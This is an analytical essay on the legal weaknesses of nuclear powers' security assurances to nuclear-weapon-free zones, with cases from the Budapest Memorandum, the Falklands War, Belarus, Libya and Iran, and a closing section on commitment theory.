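No zone's ban on stationing nuclear weapons covers ships and aircraft that carry them through the zone. The treaties written after the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea let each member decide on port calls, landings and most transit. The Latin American treaty does not mention transit, but the United States took note in its 1971 declaration of the drafters' view that each member could grant or refuse transit.

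A zone's members cannot bar all foreign ships from their territorial waters, because ships have a right of innocent passage, meaning continuous passage that does not threaten the coastal state. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly declared that warships have this right whatever their cargo, weapons or means of propulsion, and need not ask permission or give notice. Many coastal states disagree that notice is unnecessary. France and Russia have also refused to recognise the Latin American zone beyond its members' territorial waters, although its treaty draws boundaries far out in the Atlantic and Pacific.

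Members cannot easily check whether the ships they admit carry nuclear weapons, because all five nuclear powers refuse to confirm or deny it for any particular ship. The risk is currently small for American ships, because the US Navy's policy since the end of the Cold War has been not to deploy nuclear weapons on surface ships or attack submarines. But Congress has funded a nuclear-armed cruise missile for attack submarines, which the Navy plans to introduce in the 2030s. Members would then find it harder to assume that a visiting attack submarine carries no nuclear weapons.

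According to the Russian foreign ministry, Russia will not consider the Central Asian protocol binding if a member admits ships or aircraft carrying nuclear weapons, or allows such weapons to cross its territory. The treaty leaves these decisions to its members, so a member could lose Russia's guarantee by doing something the treaty permits. It could even do so unknowingly, by admitting an aircraft whose owner would not disclose the cargo. The 1988 Soviet statement on the South Pacific is narrower and appears to require an act of aggression as well.

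The South Pacific negotiators also argued over when a visit becomes stationing. Some governments feared that without limits on the length and pattern of port calls, nuclear-armed ships could remain in the region almost permanently. The negotiators left the matter to each member, but a member that refused visits could lose an ally's protection. After New Zealand refused to admit an American warship during the talks, the United States withdrew its security obligations to New Zealand under their alliance treaty, but New Zealand kept its ban.

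### Bombers and submarines in Australia

Australia has made the opposite choice, and the distinction between visiting and stationing matters most there. It is expanding the Tindal air base in the north to receive American B-52 bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. In 2023 officials told the Australian Senate that the Treaty of Rarotonga prohibits stationing nuclear weapons in Australia but does not prevent visits by foreign aircraft, and that Australia respects the American policy of neither confirming nor denying whether those aircraft carry nuclear weapons. This is a fair reading of the treaty, but it leaves Australia with no independent way to show its neighbours that a visiting bomber carries no nuclear weapons. The distinction also looks weaker as the visits become more regular.

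Under AUKUS, the partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021, Australia is to acquire submarines with nuclear reactors and conventional weapons. The Treaty of Rarotonga bans nuclear explosive devices but does not mention nuclear propulsion, so the submarines do not violate its prohibitions. The strongest objections concern "treaty spirit", the heading under which Samuel and colleagues discuss naval propulsion. The reactors will use highly enriched uranium, and Australia must agree on special arrangements with the IAEA because inspectors cannot follow the fuel aboard a submarine at sea.

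How much these conditions weaken the promise depends on how the nuclear powers apply them. China has said that AUKUS goes against the spirit of the South Pacific treaty. If it called the submarines a gross violation that endangered its security, its 1988 statement would let it reconsider its promise to Australia, and possibly to other countries too. The legal case would be weak, given what the treaty permits, but no body has the authority to overrule China's judgement.

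### Diego Garcia

The United Kingdom controls the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean, and the United States operates a major military base on the largest of them, Diego Garcia. Mauritius, a party to the African treaty, claims the islands. The African negotiators supported the claim and put the archipelago on the treaty's map, noting that its inclusion was "without prejudice to the question of sovereignty".

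The note did not satisfy the United Kingdom. When it signed and again when it ratified, the United Kingdom declared that it had no doubt about its sovereignty over the islands, did not accept that they were in the zone, and accepted no obligations there under Protocols I and II. A minister told the House of Lords that the declaration would accompany the instrument of ratification (UK Parliament, 2001). The United States also holds that the island is outside the zone and that ratifying the protocols would not affect its operations there.

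Russia responded with its own exclusion. It does not consider itself bound by Protocol I in territories where nuclear powers have military bases, or where another nuclear power considers itself unbound. Russia has an obvious reason to keep the American bomber base at Diego Garcia on its list of possible targets. But the wording, read literally, also means that any African state could lose Russia's promise for part of its territory by leasing an airfield to France or the United States.

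In May 2025 the United Kingdom signed an agreement to hand the Chagos Islands to Mauritius and lease back the base on Diego Garcia for 99 years, with an option for 40 more. Signing did not transfer sovereignty, because both states still had to ratify the agreement and the United Kingdom needed to pass legislation. The State Department welcomed the agreement when it was signed, but President Trump denounced it in January 2026. The British bill was still before Parliament early that year.

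Kane and Opatowski conclude that the handover does not alter the previous arrangements. That is convincing for the daily running of the base and for part of Russia's exclusion, which would last as long as a nuclear power had a base on the island, but less so for the British exclusion, which rests on the claim that the territory is British. If sovereignty over Diego Garcia passed to Mauritius, a zone member, Mauritius would have to prevent the stationing of nuclear weapons at a base it did not control.

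A zone's obligations can cover territory that is still in dispute. Cuba has long demanded the return of Guantánamo Bay, but when the United States ratified Additional Protocol I to the Latin American treaty in 1981, it accepted that the protocol applied to its naval base there. Argentina and the United Kingdom both accepted obligations covering the Falkland Islands despite their rival claims. But Spain has stayed out of the African protocol on overseas territories because it regards the Canary Islands, Ceuta and Melilla as integral parts of Spain. France takes the same view of Mayotte, which the Comoros claim, but declared that it could join as the state legally responsible for the island. It added that it could still move nuclear devices between its territories in the zone.

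### The Central Asian clause on earlier treaties

France, the United Kingdom and the United States feared that its members' existing alliance with Russia would defeat the Central Asian zone. Article 12 of the zone's treaty preserves members' rights and obligations under earlier agreements. For Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, these include the 1992 Collective Security Treaty (also called the Tashkent Treaty), which requires them and Russia to help one another against attack. The three Western powers saw a risk that Russia could use this duty to justify deploying nuclear weapons in the zone, which would leave them bound by a promise not to use nuclear weapons against states hosting Russia's.

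Consultations in 2013 removed the obstacle. Russia and the Central Asian states affirmed that the Tashkent Treaty did not permit Russia to deploy nuclear weapons in the zone, and all five nuclear powers signed the protocol in May 2014. When France and the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, they attached interpretative statements that strengthened the zone by putting this understanding on record.

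The United States had also objected to an earlier draft that would have let neighbouring states apply to join. It wanted to know in advance which territory its promise would cover, and the negotiators dropped the provision.

### The campaign for withdrawal

The main pressure on the nuclear powers to withdraw their statements comes from the Agency for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean (OPANAL), to which all 33 members of the zone belong. Samuel and colleagues consider OPANAL the clearest example of institutional continuity among the zones, and that continuity has allowed it to pursue the matter for decades. It has repeatedly called on the powers to revise or withdraw their statements, arguing, like Argentina, that the treaty forbids reservations, whatever they are called. Fairness is another argument for withdrawal, because the members accepted their own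 ban without comparable exceptions.

The United States maintains that such statements are accepted and harmless. This view has some support in the lack of objections noted by the International Court of Justice. Russia describes its reservations as clarifications that do not affect states that respect the letter and spirit of the treaties. In 2024, at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, an American representative defended the compliance condition by asking whether a state should keep the assurances it had received if it broke its safeguards agreement and seemed able to acquire nuclear weapons quickly.

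A nuclear power can reasonably withdraw its promise from a state that is building a bomb, because that state has abandoned the bargain on which the promise rests. This reasoning does not justify France's broad appeal to self-defence. A state that has joined the ban on chemical weapons cannot use them merely because someone has attacked it, and a ratified promise not to use nuclear weapons should limit self-defence in the same way. Otherwise the promise protects a zone member only from an unprovoked nuclear attack, which the UN Charter already forbids.

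The claim that the statements have done no harm is harder to assess. No nuclear power is known to have invoked one to release itself from a protocol, and the Latin American zone has functioned with the statements in place for half a century. But they would matter most in a crisis, when a member would need to know whether the promise still covered it, and that might depend on what a nuclear power meant by "support".

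A state can ordinarily withdraw a statement by written notice, without the other parties' agreement. But the US Senate gave its consent in April 1971 subject to the understandings in the American declaration, as the United Nations recorded that year, so a president who wanted to drop them might have to return to the Senate.

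## What has happened when a promise was tested

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so no nuclear power has broken a promise not to use one. Other actions have strained the promises. Russia invaded Ukraine after promising to respect its borders, and the United Kingdom took nuclear weapons to the Falklands War, in waters around a nuclear-weapon-free zone. The promises did not cover conventional attacks, such as those on Libya and Iran.

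### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, but Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukrainian politicians disagreed about what to do with the arsenal. In November 1993 the parliament approved the START I arms reduction treaty but proposed to dismantle only 36 per cent of the missile launchers and 42 per cent of the warheads. By then some warhead components had passed their working life, and Ukraine could not maintain them.

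In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia and receive reactor fuel in return. The deadline for removing them, June 1996, stayed in private letters because it was so unpopular in Ukraine. The political half of the bargain followed in Budapest on 5 December 1994, when Ukraine joined the NPT, and Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States signed a memorandum with it. They signed nearly identical ones with Belarus and Kazakhstan. In Ukraine's memorandum the three powers made six commitments:

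1. To respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders.
2. To refrain from the threat or use of force against Ukraine, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter.
3. To refrain from using economic coercion to gain advantages over it.
4. To seek immediate Security Council action to help Ukraine if it suffers an act of aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used".
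5. Not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacks them, their territories, their forces or their allies in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon state.
6. To consult if questions arise about these commitments.

The first two commitments mostly repeat duties that every state already has under the UN Charter, so Ukraine's main gain from them was that three powers made these promises to it by name. The fourth is a positive security assurance. The fifth is a negative security assurance, with the same exception that the United Kingdom attached to its zone protocols.

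Ukraine had wanted guarantees, but the State Department's lawyers objected that a guarantee would imply a duty to use military force, which the United States was not offering. The Ukrainian and Russian texts still use a word that means "guarantees", so the American negotiators stated for the record that it should be understood in every language as the weaker English word, "assurances". Ukrainian voters reading their own text could easily have thought they had been promised more.

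On the usual reading of the promise to seek Security Council action, the phrase about nuclear weapons applies to acts of aggression as well as threats, so a conventional invasion would not trigger the clause. A broader reading would include any act of aggression. Even then, the three powers promised only to seek action from a Council in which each of them has a veto.

The consultation clause sets no deadline and names no one to convene a meeting, and the memorandum provides no court or arbitrator to rule on a breach. The memorandum's legal force was in dispute even before Russia attacked Ukraine. In 2013, Belarus complained that American sanctions violated the ban on economic coercion, and the United States answered that the sanctions targeted human rights abuses and that the memorandum was not legally binding.

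### Crimea and the invasion of 2022

In late February 2014 Russian troops seized airports and other key sites in Crimea. Ukraine called for consultations, and on 5 March its foreign minister met his American and British counterparts in Paris. Russia refused to take part, although its foreign minister was in the city. Ten days later Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that would have declared the coming referendum in Crimea invalid. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted for the draft and China abstained. Russia annexed the peninsula within the week. The United States and the United Kingdom imposed sanctions and sent aid, but ruled out direct military intervention, which the memorandum did not require.

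On 19 February 2022 President Volodymyr Zelensky told the Munich Security Conference that Ukraine had asked for consultations three times since 2014 without success and would now ask a fourth time. Russia launched its full-scale invasion five days later. On 25 February, 11 members of the Security Council voted for a resolution deploring the attack, but Russia vetoed it. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, condemned the invasion on 2 March by 141 votes to 5, but it cannot order a state to withdraw its troops.

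One of Russia's defenses of its conduct came from President Vladimir Putin, who argued in March 2014 that the uprising in Kyiv had been a revolution and had produced a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. But a change of government, even by revolution, does not cancel a state's agreements. Russia also kept treating Ukraine as the same state, for example by negotiating the Minsk ceasefire agreements with it.

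In 2016 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov claimed that the memorandum contained only one obligation, not to attack Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who helped draft it, replied that anyone could disprove this with less than 30 seconds of searching. Russia has also argued that it never promised to force Crimeans to remain in Ukraine, but Russian troops controlled Crimea during the referendum. Another Russian argument is that the United States broke the memorandum first by instigating a coup. Even if this were true, it would be a complaint against the United States and would not release Russia from its promise to Ukraine.

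Putin justified the 2022 invasion as self-defence, which the second commitment of the Budapest Memorandum allows. He claimed to be defending two breakaway regions that Russia had recognised as states three days before. Almost no other government recognised them, so there was no state for Russia to defend. But the memorandum let each signatory judge when the exception applied. France's declarations on the protocols to nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties have the same weakness.

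The promise not to use nuclear weapons has held so far, though Russia has made threats. On the first day of the invasion, Putin warned anyone tempted to interfere of consequences they had never seen in their history. *Nuclear Threats Under International Law Part I* (2024) points out that Russia's general assurances to non-nuclear states have only ever covered the use of nuclear weapons, not threats to use them. The fifth Budapest commitment has the same gap, although the second forbids the threat of force in general. The zone protocols cover both use and threats, so on this point Zambia and Uzbekistan, which belong to zones, have a broader promise from Russia than Ukraine received for giving up an arsenal.

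### Talks on new guarantees for Ukraine

Ukraine now insists on guarantees in the strict sense. At talks in Berlin in December 2025, American envoys offered it protection similar to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all. According to Global News' *Ukraine peace talks see agreements on security guarantees, EU membership* (2025), American officials said the administration would submit the agreement to the Senate, but they did not say whether it would be submitted as a treaty, which would require a two-thirds majority. European leaders proposed to lead a multinational force inside Ukraine with American support. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said he had heard American negotiators commit to a military response if Russia attacked again, according to RFE/RL's *Zelenskyy*.

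Almost a year later the offer was still vague. The Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026), which relies partly on unnamed officials, reported that American negotiators had privately ruled out sending troops or setting up bases. One American official said that the package could include "support or other measures". Zelensky has told allies that he does not understand what the commitment would mean without troops or bases. Article 5 itself lets each ally decide what action to take, including whether to use force, and the proposed "Article 5-like" arrangement does not yet specify who would respond.

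Zelensky also wants Congress to approve the guarantees, and he wants them to outlast President Trump, who has about two years left in office. In November he complained that he had seen nothing in writing about how the partners would defend Ukraine, although American officials had said the previous December that they had given the Ukrainians a detailed document. The United States prefers to write the guarantees into the final peace agreement.

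Russia's consent is the other obstacle. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 9 November 2026 that any guarantees would have to be acceptable to Moscow. Russian officials have called foreign troops in Ukraine a "legitimate target", and on 20 November Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov again ruled out Ukrainian membership of NATO. One American official told the Kyiv Independent that Putin seemed more willing in private to consider something like Article 5, but nothing in Russia's public position supports this. If Russia has to approve the guarantee, it is likely to approve only a weak one.

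France, the United Kingdom and Ukraine signed a declaration of intent in early 2026 to deploy a multinational force after the war. European governments still have to settle which countries would send troops, what mandate the troops would have, and what they would do if Russia broke the ceasefire.

There was some progress on 30 November, when General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands American forces in Europe and NATO's military operations, went to Kyiv to meet Zelensky and EU representatives. According to UA.News' *Zelenskyy Summarized the Results of Talks with the U.S. and the EU* (2026), it was his first visit since the full-scale war began, and the negotiators were to work out the details over the following weeks, before a Ukrainian-American summit. In a post reproduced by the Greek news site enikos.gr in *Ζελένσκι* (2026), Zelensky wrote that the American and European sides had jointly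 confirmed specific options and provisions, but he did not describe them. At the beginning of December, Ukraine still had no guarantee in force.

### Nuclear depth bombs in the Falklands War

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory that it claims, on 2 April 1982. The United Kingdom sent a naval task force to recapture them. Some of the ships sailed with their normal equipment, which included nuclear depth bombs for aircraft to drop on submarines. The ministers directing the war had not known that the bombs were aboard.

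The British government refused for two decades to confirm that its Falklands task force had carried nuclear weapons. On 27 April 1982 Viscount Trenchard, a defence minister, assured the House of Lords that there was no question of using nuclear weapons in the dispute. When another peer asked in July for a categorical statement that the task force had carried none, Trenchard replied that he had nothing to add to his April answer (Hansard, 1982). In 2003 the Ministry of Defence confirmed that several ships had carried nuclear depth charges. It said it had moved them from ship to ship to keep them out of the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone, according to RTÉ's *Nuclear arms on Falkland ships*.

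The number of weapons is less certain. A file described by Declassified UK, an investigative news site, lists 18 on the carrier HMS Hermes in mid-May, 12 on the carrier HMS Invincible and one on a supply ship. But it is unclear from the file whether these 31 include inert rounds, which the navy used to monitor wear on its weapons. The naval historian Norman Polmar had earlier counted 30 live weapons on four warships. Asked for the total under freedom of information law, the Ministry of Defence (2020) could find no record of it and referred to a table of transfers between ships, which gives dates and places but not the number of live weapons moved.

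Argentina had almost no legal protection of its own. The promise in Additional Protocol II covers the treaty's parties, and Argentina had signed the treaty in 1967 without ratifying it. Its military government told the United States in 1977 that it would ratify but did not. Argentina had not joined the NPT either, and Britain's general assurance of 1978 was meant for states that had formally renounced nuclear weapons.

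However, Additional Protocol I did require the United Kingdom to keep nuclear weapons out of the islands. The UK took this to include their territorial waters, which then extended three miles from the coast. The requirement did not apply to the high seas beyond, because the treaty's wider ocean boundaries would take effect only once every eligible state had joined.

### Whether the protocol changed British decisions

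British officials took the zone into account from the start. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* catalogue lists a six-page Ministry of Defence minute covering the treaty, Argentina's failure to ratify it and the British assurance. On 8 April the War Cabinet, the small group of ministers running the campaign, accepted Foreign Secretary Francis Pym's proposal to remove the weapons. Defence Secretary John Nott had wanted to delay the decision, according to the foundation.

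Three days later the ministers reluctantly reversed that decision. The navy argued that unloading the weapons at Ascension Island, a British base in the Atlantic, would delay the fleet and could not be kept secret. It may have overstated the delay, because a defence official had advised that the weapons could in principle be unloaded during a planned 24-hour stop without upsetting the timetable (Margaret Thatcher Foundation). Naval commanders also had a military reason to keep the weapons, since Soviet submarines might join the war. The Chiefs of Staff recommended gathering the weapons on the two carriers, where they would be better protected (Margaret Thatcher Foundation).

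Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher ordered ships carrying nuclear weapons to stay more than three miles from the Falklands, because entering territorial waters might breach the treaty. This is good evidence that the protocol affected where the weapons went, but it did not keep them out of the war. The ships carrying them operated inside the exclusion zone Britain had declared around the islands. The War Cabinet ordered the weapons home on 28 May, after Argentine aircraft had sunk several ships and raised the prospect of losing one with nuclear weapons aboard. Fear of an accident seems to have influenced that decision more than the treaty did.

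There is little sign that the protocol stopped Britain from using nuclear weapons. Lawrence Freedman, the official historian of the campaign, found no evidence that ministers had considered using them. They would have been grossly out of proportion to the threat, and 93 per cent of Britons polled that April opposed their use. However, a former head of the Ministry of Defence later recalled Thatcher telling him that she would have considered it if British forces had faced defeat. Britain's specific promise not to use them would have applied only if Argentina had been a full party to the treaty, which it was not.

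### What Argentina could do about it

Argentina's only specialised forum during the Falklands War was OPANAL, the agency of the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone. Argentina could not call an emergency meeting because it had not ratified the Treaty of Tlatelolco, and the war was over in ten weeks. *Tlatelolco Tested* (Musto 2015) uses OPANAL's archives to reconstruct what happened there. In a memorandum of 21 April 1982, the agency's secretariat concluded that Britain had brought no nuclear weapons into the theatre of war. It is not clear how the secretariat could have known this, and the British carriers were then sailing south with nuclear weapons aboard.

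The agency debated the matter at its regular conference in Jamaica in May 1983. Argentina accused Britain of bringing nuclear weapons into the zone and of using nuclear-powered submarines for war, one of which had sunk the cruiser General Belgrano. The British representative denied any violation and replied that Britain at least had obligations under the treaty, while Argentina had not ratified it. He also argued that the area of conflict lay outside the zone because Argentina had not fully joined. That is hard to reconcile with Thatcher's order of the year before, which assumed that the protocol applied around the islands. Héctor Gros Espiell, a former head of OPANAL, also thought it applied there. He argued that the islands were British territory, so Britain's obligations covered them whatever Argentina had done.

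France and the United States supported Britain, and the Soviet Union kept silent on the question. Latin American states were divided. Panama and Nicaragua backed Argentina, while Chile, which had secretly helped the British, stayed out of the debate. The conference adopted Resolution 170, which required no one to act. It took note of the British denial, noted the Argentine allegations "with concern" and expressed concern about nuclear-powered submarines in combat.

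The dispute pushed the region to look harder at whether the nuclear powers were keeping their promises. Brazil, which like Argentina was not yet fully bound by the treaty, complained that no procedure existed to verify this. It worked with Mexico and others on a resolution asking OPANAL's council to study the problem. But OPANAL never obtained the right to inspect a British warship, and the facts came out only because journalists and historians kept asking.

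When Britain admitted in 2003 that the weapons had been there, Argentina's president asked for an apology. When the numbers later came out, the Argentine foreign ministry threatened to take the matter to international bodies if Britain did not provide answers, the Buenos Aires Times reported. By then the weapons had been out of service for decades.

### Belarus changes sides

Belarus received the same assurances as Ukraine in Budapest, and the last Soviet warheads left it in 1996. Its constitution declared the aim of making the country a nuclear-free zone, and in the 1990s its diplomats campaigned for a wider zone in Central and Eastern Europe. The wider zone never came about, so Belarus had no zone treaty to prevent it from hosting another state's weapons.

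President Alexander Lukashenko's government removed the nuclear-free clause through a referendum on 27 February 2022, three days after Russian troops had used Belarus to invade Ukraine. In March 2023 Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons there, and in June he said that the first warheads had arrived. No international inspectors have verified the number. In December 2024 the two countries signed a treaty on security guarantees, and Russia's revised nuclear doctrine also allows a nuclear response to some conventional attacks on Belarus.

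The other Budapest signatories had no remedy. The memorandum sets out the guarantors' commitments, and Belarus did not promise them that it would refuse foreign weapons. The NPT forbids Belarus to acquire control over nuclear weapons, but Russia says that it keeps control of the weapons itself and compares the arrangement to American bombs stationed in Europe under NATO. Western governments condemned the deployment but could not stop it.

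If Belarus had belonged to a nuclear-weapon-free zone, the legal position would have been clearer, because all five zone treaties ban stationing nuclear weapons on members' territory, no matter who controls them. Belarus would have had to withdraw from the treaty before hosting Russian weapons, though this probably would not have restrained a government so dependent on Russia. An assurance may fail because the protected state chooses, or is pressured, to trade it for protection by one of the powers that gave it.

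### Libya and conventional attack

In December 2003 Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American and British experts helped remove the nuclear equipment, and Libya regained trade and diplomatic relations with the West. But it received no commitment that other countries would defend it or leave its government in power. In 2005 it ratified the Treaty of Pelindaba, whose protocol gave it binding promises from France and the United Kingdom not to use nuclear weapons against it.

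Gaddafi's forces began to crush an uprising in early 2011. On 17 March the Security Council authorised member states to use force to protect civilians. Ten members voted in favour and five, including China and Russia, abstained. France, the United Kingdom and the United States began air strikes two days later, and NATO then took command. Rebels captured and killed Gaddafi in October. Russia and China later complained that the campaign had gone beyond protecting civilians and become a war to change the government.

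Whether or not that complaint was fair, France and the United Kingdom kept their promise under the African protocol, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Council's authorisation also meant that Libya could not expect help from the Council.

Other governments still drew a lesson about disarmament. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the bargain with Libya had been a trick to disarm the country before invading it. Libya had no working nuclear weapon in 2003, so it did not lose a deterrent by giving up its programme. But the Libyan case suggests that a similar exchange would not protect another leader from conventional attack.

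### The attacks on Iran

Iran has been a non-nuclear member of the NPT since 1970 but does not belong to a nuclear-weapon-free zone. In 1974 it joined Egypt in proposing one for the Middle East, but it was never established. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a larger war against Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes.

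Israel and the United States used only conventional weapons against Iran, so their attacks did not test a negative security assurance. Israel has never given one and doesn't officially acknowledge having a nuclear arsenal. The American assurance depends on compliance, and the finding of 12 June gave Washington grounds to say that Iran had lost it. Iran's foreign minister called the American strikes a violation of both the NPT and the UN Charter. The Charter argument is much stronger, because no article of the NPT forbids attacks on nuclear facilities.

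In June 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reminded governments that resolutions of the agency's General Conference had described armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as violations of the UN Charter and international law. Those resolutions are not binding, but the Treaty of Pelindaba is, and it forbids its members to attack nuclear installations in the African zone by conventional or other means. Nuclear powers that ratify its protocol promise not to contribute to a violation of the treaty, but the protocol does not bar them from attacking those installations themselves.

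In 1981, after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. In June 2025 the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran's nuclear sites, and the Council adopted no resolution against the strikes.

### Resolutions 255 and 984

The UN Security Council has twice told states without nuclear weapons that they could expect its help. In Resolution 255 of June 1968, which accompanied the opening of the NPT for signature, it recognised that nuclear aggression against such a state, or the threat of it, would require immediate action by the Council, above all by its nuclear-armed permanent members. It also welcomed the intention of the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States to provide or support assistance. Five states abstained, including France and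 India.

The Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 984 on 11 April 1995, a month before NPT members extended the treaty indefinitely. This time all five nuclear powers gave both positive and negative assurances. The resolution describes the possible help in more detail: investigation, measures to settle the dispute, medical, technical or humanitarian aid, and compensation from the aggressor. Like the fourth commitment in Budapest, it applies only when nuclear weapons are involved, which excludes most of what has happened to Ukraine and all of what happened to Libya and Iran.

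The Council did not adopt Resolution 984 under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with enforcement, and it only took note of the nuclear powers' negative assurances. According to *Nuclear Threats Under International Law Part I*, the resolution therefore could not make the assurances legally binding. They might still bind as public statements. In 1974, in a case about French nuclear tests in the Pacific, the International Court of Justice held that a public statement can bind a state if the state intends it to. The Court added that statements limiting a state's freedom of action should be read narrowly.

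In 1995, France and the United States resisted the idea that their security assurances were binding declarations. Some lawyers reply that they cannot now deny it, because other states relied on the assurances when they agreed to extend the NPT. France accepted in 2023 that its assurance was binding, and China's wording and long consistency suggest that its assurance is binding too. The American and British positions remain unclear. In a 2022 joint statement with France, the two countries reaffirmed their assurances and referred separately to their "legally binding obligations" under other agreements.

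### The veto and the World Court

Even a binding promise needs enforcement, and the five states that sign the zone protocols are also the permanent members of the Security Council, where each can veto a resolution. If one of them attacked a zone member, it could veto the Council's response. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but this rule does not cover enforcement measures, and the Council has seldom applied it. A guarantor can also veto action against an ally.

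The system works better when the threat comes from a state other than the five powers. If North Korea threatened an African state with nuclear weapons, the five could in principle agree on a response, since none would have to vote against itself.

Since 2022 the General Assembly has met automatically within ten working days of a veto to debate it. The state that cast the veto must then defend its vote in public. The debate does not reverse the veto, and the Assembly can only recommend sanctions or military aid.

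No state has a veto at the International Court of Justice, but the Court can hear a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons did not settle the legal status of the assurances. The Court said that any threat or use of these weapons "should" be compatible with undertakings that expressly deal with nuclear weapons, and lawyers disagree about whether "should" expresses an obligation.

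Of the five nuclear powers, only the United Kingdom currently accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance for disputes in general. In 2017 it excluded disputes connected with nuclear weapons unless the other four agree to take part. A few months earlier, it had narrowly defeated a case that the Marshall Islands brought over its failure to negotiate disarmament. To sue over a broken protocol, a zone member would therefore probably need the offender's consent or another treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction.

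Two days after Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine sued it at the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention, arguing that Russia had falsely accused Ukraine of genocide to justify the war. On 16 March the Court ordered Russia, by 13 votes to 2, to suspend its military operations. Russia ignored the order. In 2024 the Court decided that the convention did not give it jurisdiction over the legality of the invasion, and allowed only a narrower claim to proceed.

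Even a final judgment depends on the Council for enforcement. In June 1986 the Court found that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance with the judgment, but the United States vetoed the resolution that October.

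## Why a strong state keeps or breaks a promise to weaker ones

No court or council can compel a nuclear power to keep its promise to a zone. The power will keep it only if it would lose more than it would gain by breaking it, and it will judge this when the occasion arises, perhaps decades after signing. Even a government that signs sincerely cannot bind its successors.

### The commitment problem

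The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that this inability also hurts whoever makes the promise. Companies benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because few people would lend to a company they could not take to court. The nuclear powers have mostly avoided the risk of lawsuits by refusing or limiting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. This preserves their freedom of action but makes their promises worth less.

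Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treated commitment problems as one of two main reasons why rational governments fight. War is costly, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. They have a commitment problem when they cannot reach that settlement because at least one of them would have an incentive to break it later. Fearon's example is two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone.

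The gunslingers understand each other perfectly, so better communication would not help them. Expecting to meet every day for years would not help either. A cheat usually risks losing future cooperation, but here the victim is dead and cannot retaliate. A small state might be equally unable to respond after a nuclear attack, so fear of other states' reactions would have to restrain the attacker.

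Changes in power create a similar problem. A state that is growing stronger may promise not to exploit its strength, but once it is stronger, its neighbours will have to accept demands they could refuse now. Fearon shows that if a state expects its loss of power to be large compared with the damage it would suffer in a war, it may do better to attack at once. This can be true even if it expects no invasion later, because the peace it would have to accept may be worse than fighting now.

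Some concessions themselves make the state that receives them more powerful. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of Finland's main reasons was fear that he would use the islands to press for more. The Soviet Union attacked that November, although both governments had wanted to avoid a war.

Nuclear weapons are also a source of bargaining power, so a state that gives them up is less able to enforce what it was promised in return. Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum when it was weak and broke it after it had recovered. Most zone members took a much smaller risk because they had no weapons programme to give up, so joining hardly changed their strength relative to the nuclear powers.

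### Tying hands and paying in advance

A government can make a promise more believable by tying its hands or by sinking costs, terms used by Fearon (1997) in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. It ties its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word, for example by making the promise so publicly that voters would punish it for backing down. It sinks costs by spending money now, for example on mobilising troops, that it can't recover whatever happens afterwards.

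Only tying hands changes how keeping the promise compares with breaking it in a crisis, because money already spent is gone either way. But a government that did not care about the outcome would probably not have spent the money, so others can learn something about its intentions from the spending.

Ratifying a protocol mainly ties a state's hands, because opponents at home and abroad can cite the legal text against a later government that wants to break the promise. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, extends Fearon's distinction from crises to institutions, which can help states make commitments or signal their intentions. Getting a protocol through the US Senate would do some of both, because an administration would also have to spend political effort that it could use elsewhere.

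Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observes that military measures such as mobilisation cost money whatever the outcome and also improve a state's chances if war comes, which makes it more willing to fight, although in his model a government may still bluff. These two effects help to explain why Ukraine wants foreign troops on its territory as well as a written guarantee. Stationing troops is expensive, and a government would find it harder to stand aside if its troops were attacked.

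An equivalent for a promise not to attack is harder to find. A nuclear power cannot station anything in Samoa or Zambia that would stop it firing a missile from elsewhere. It could give up the weapons it would need for an attack, but the five powers keep theirs to deter one another and will not disarm for the sake of a zone.

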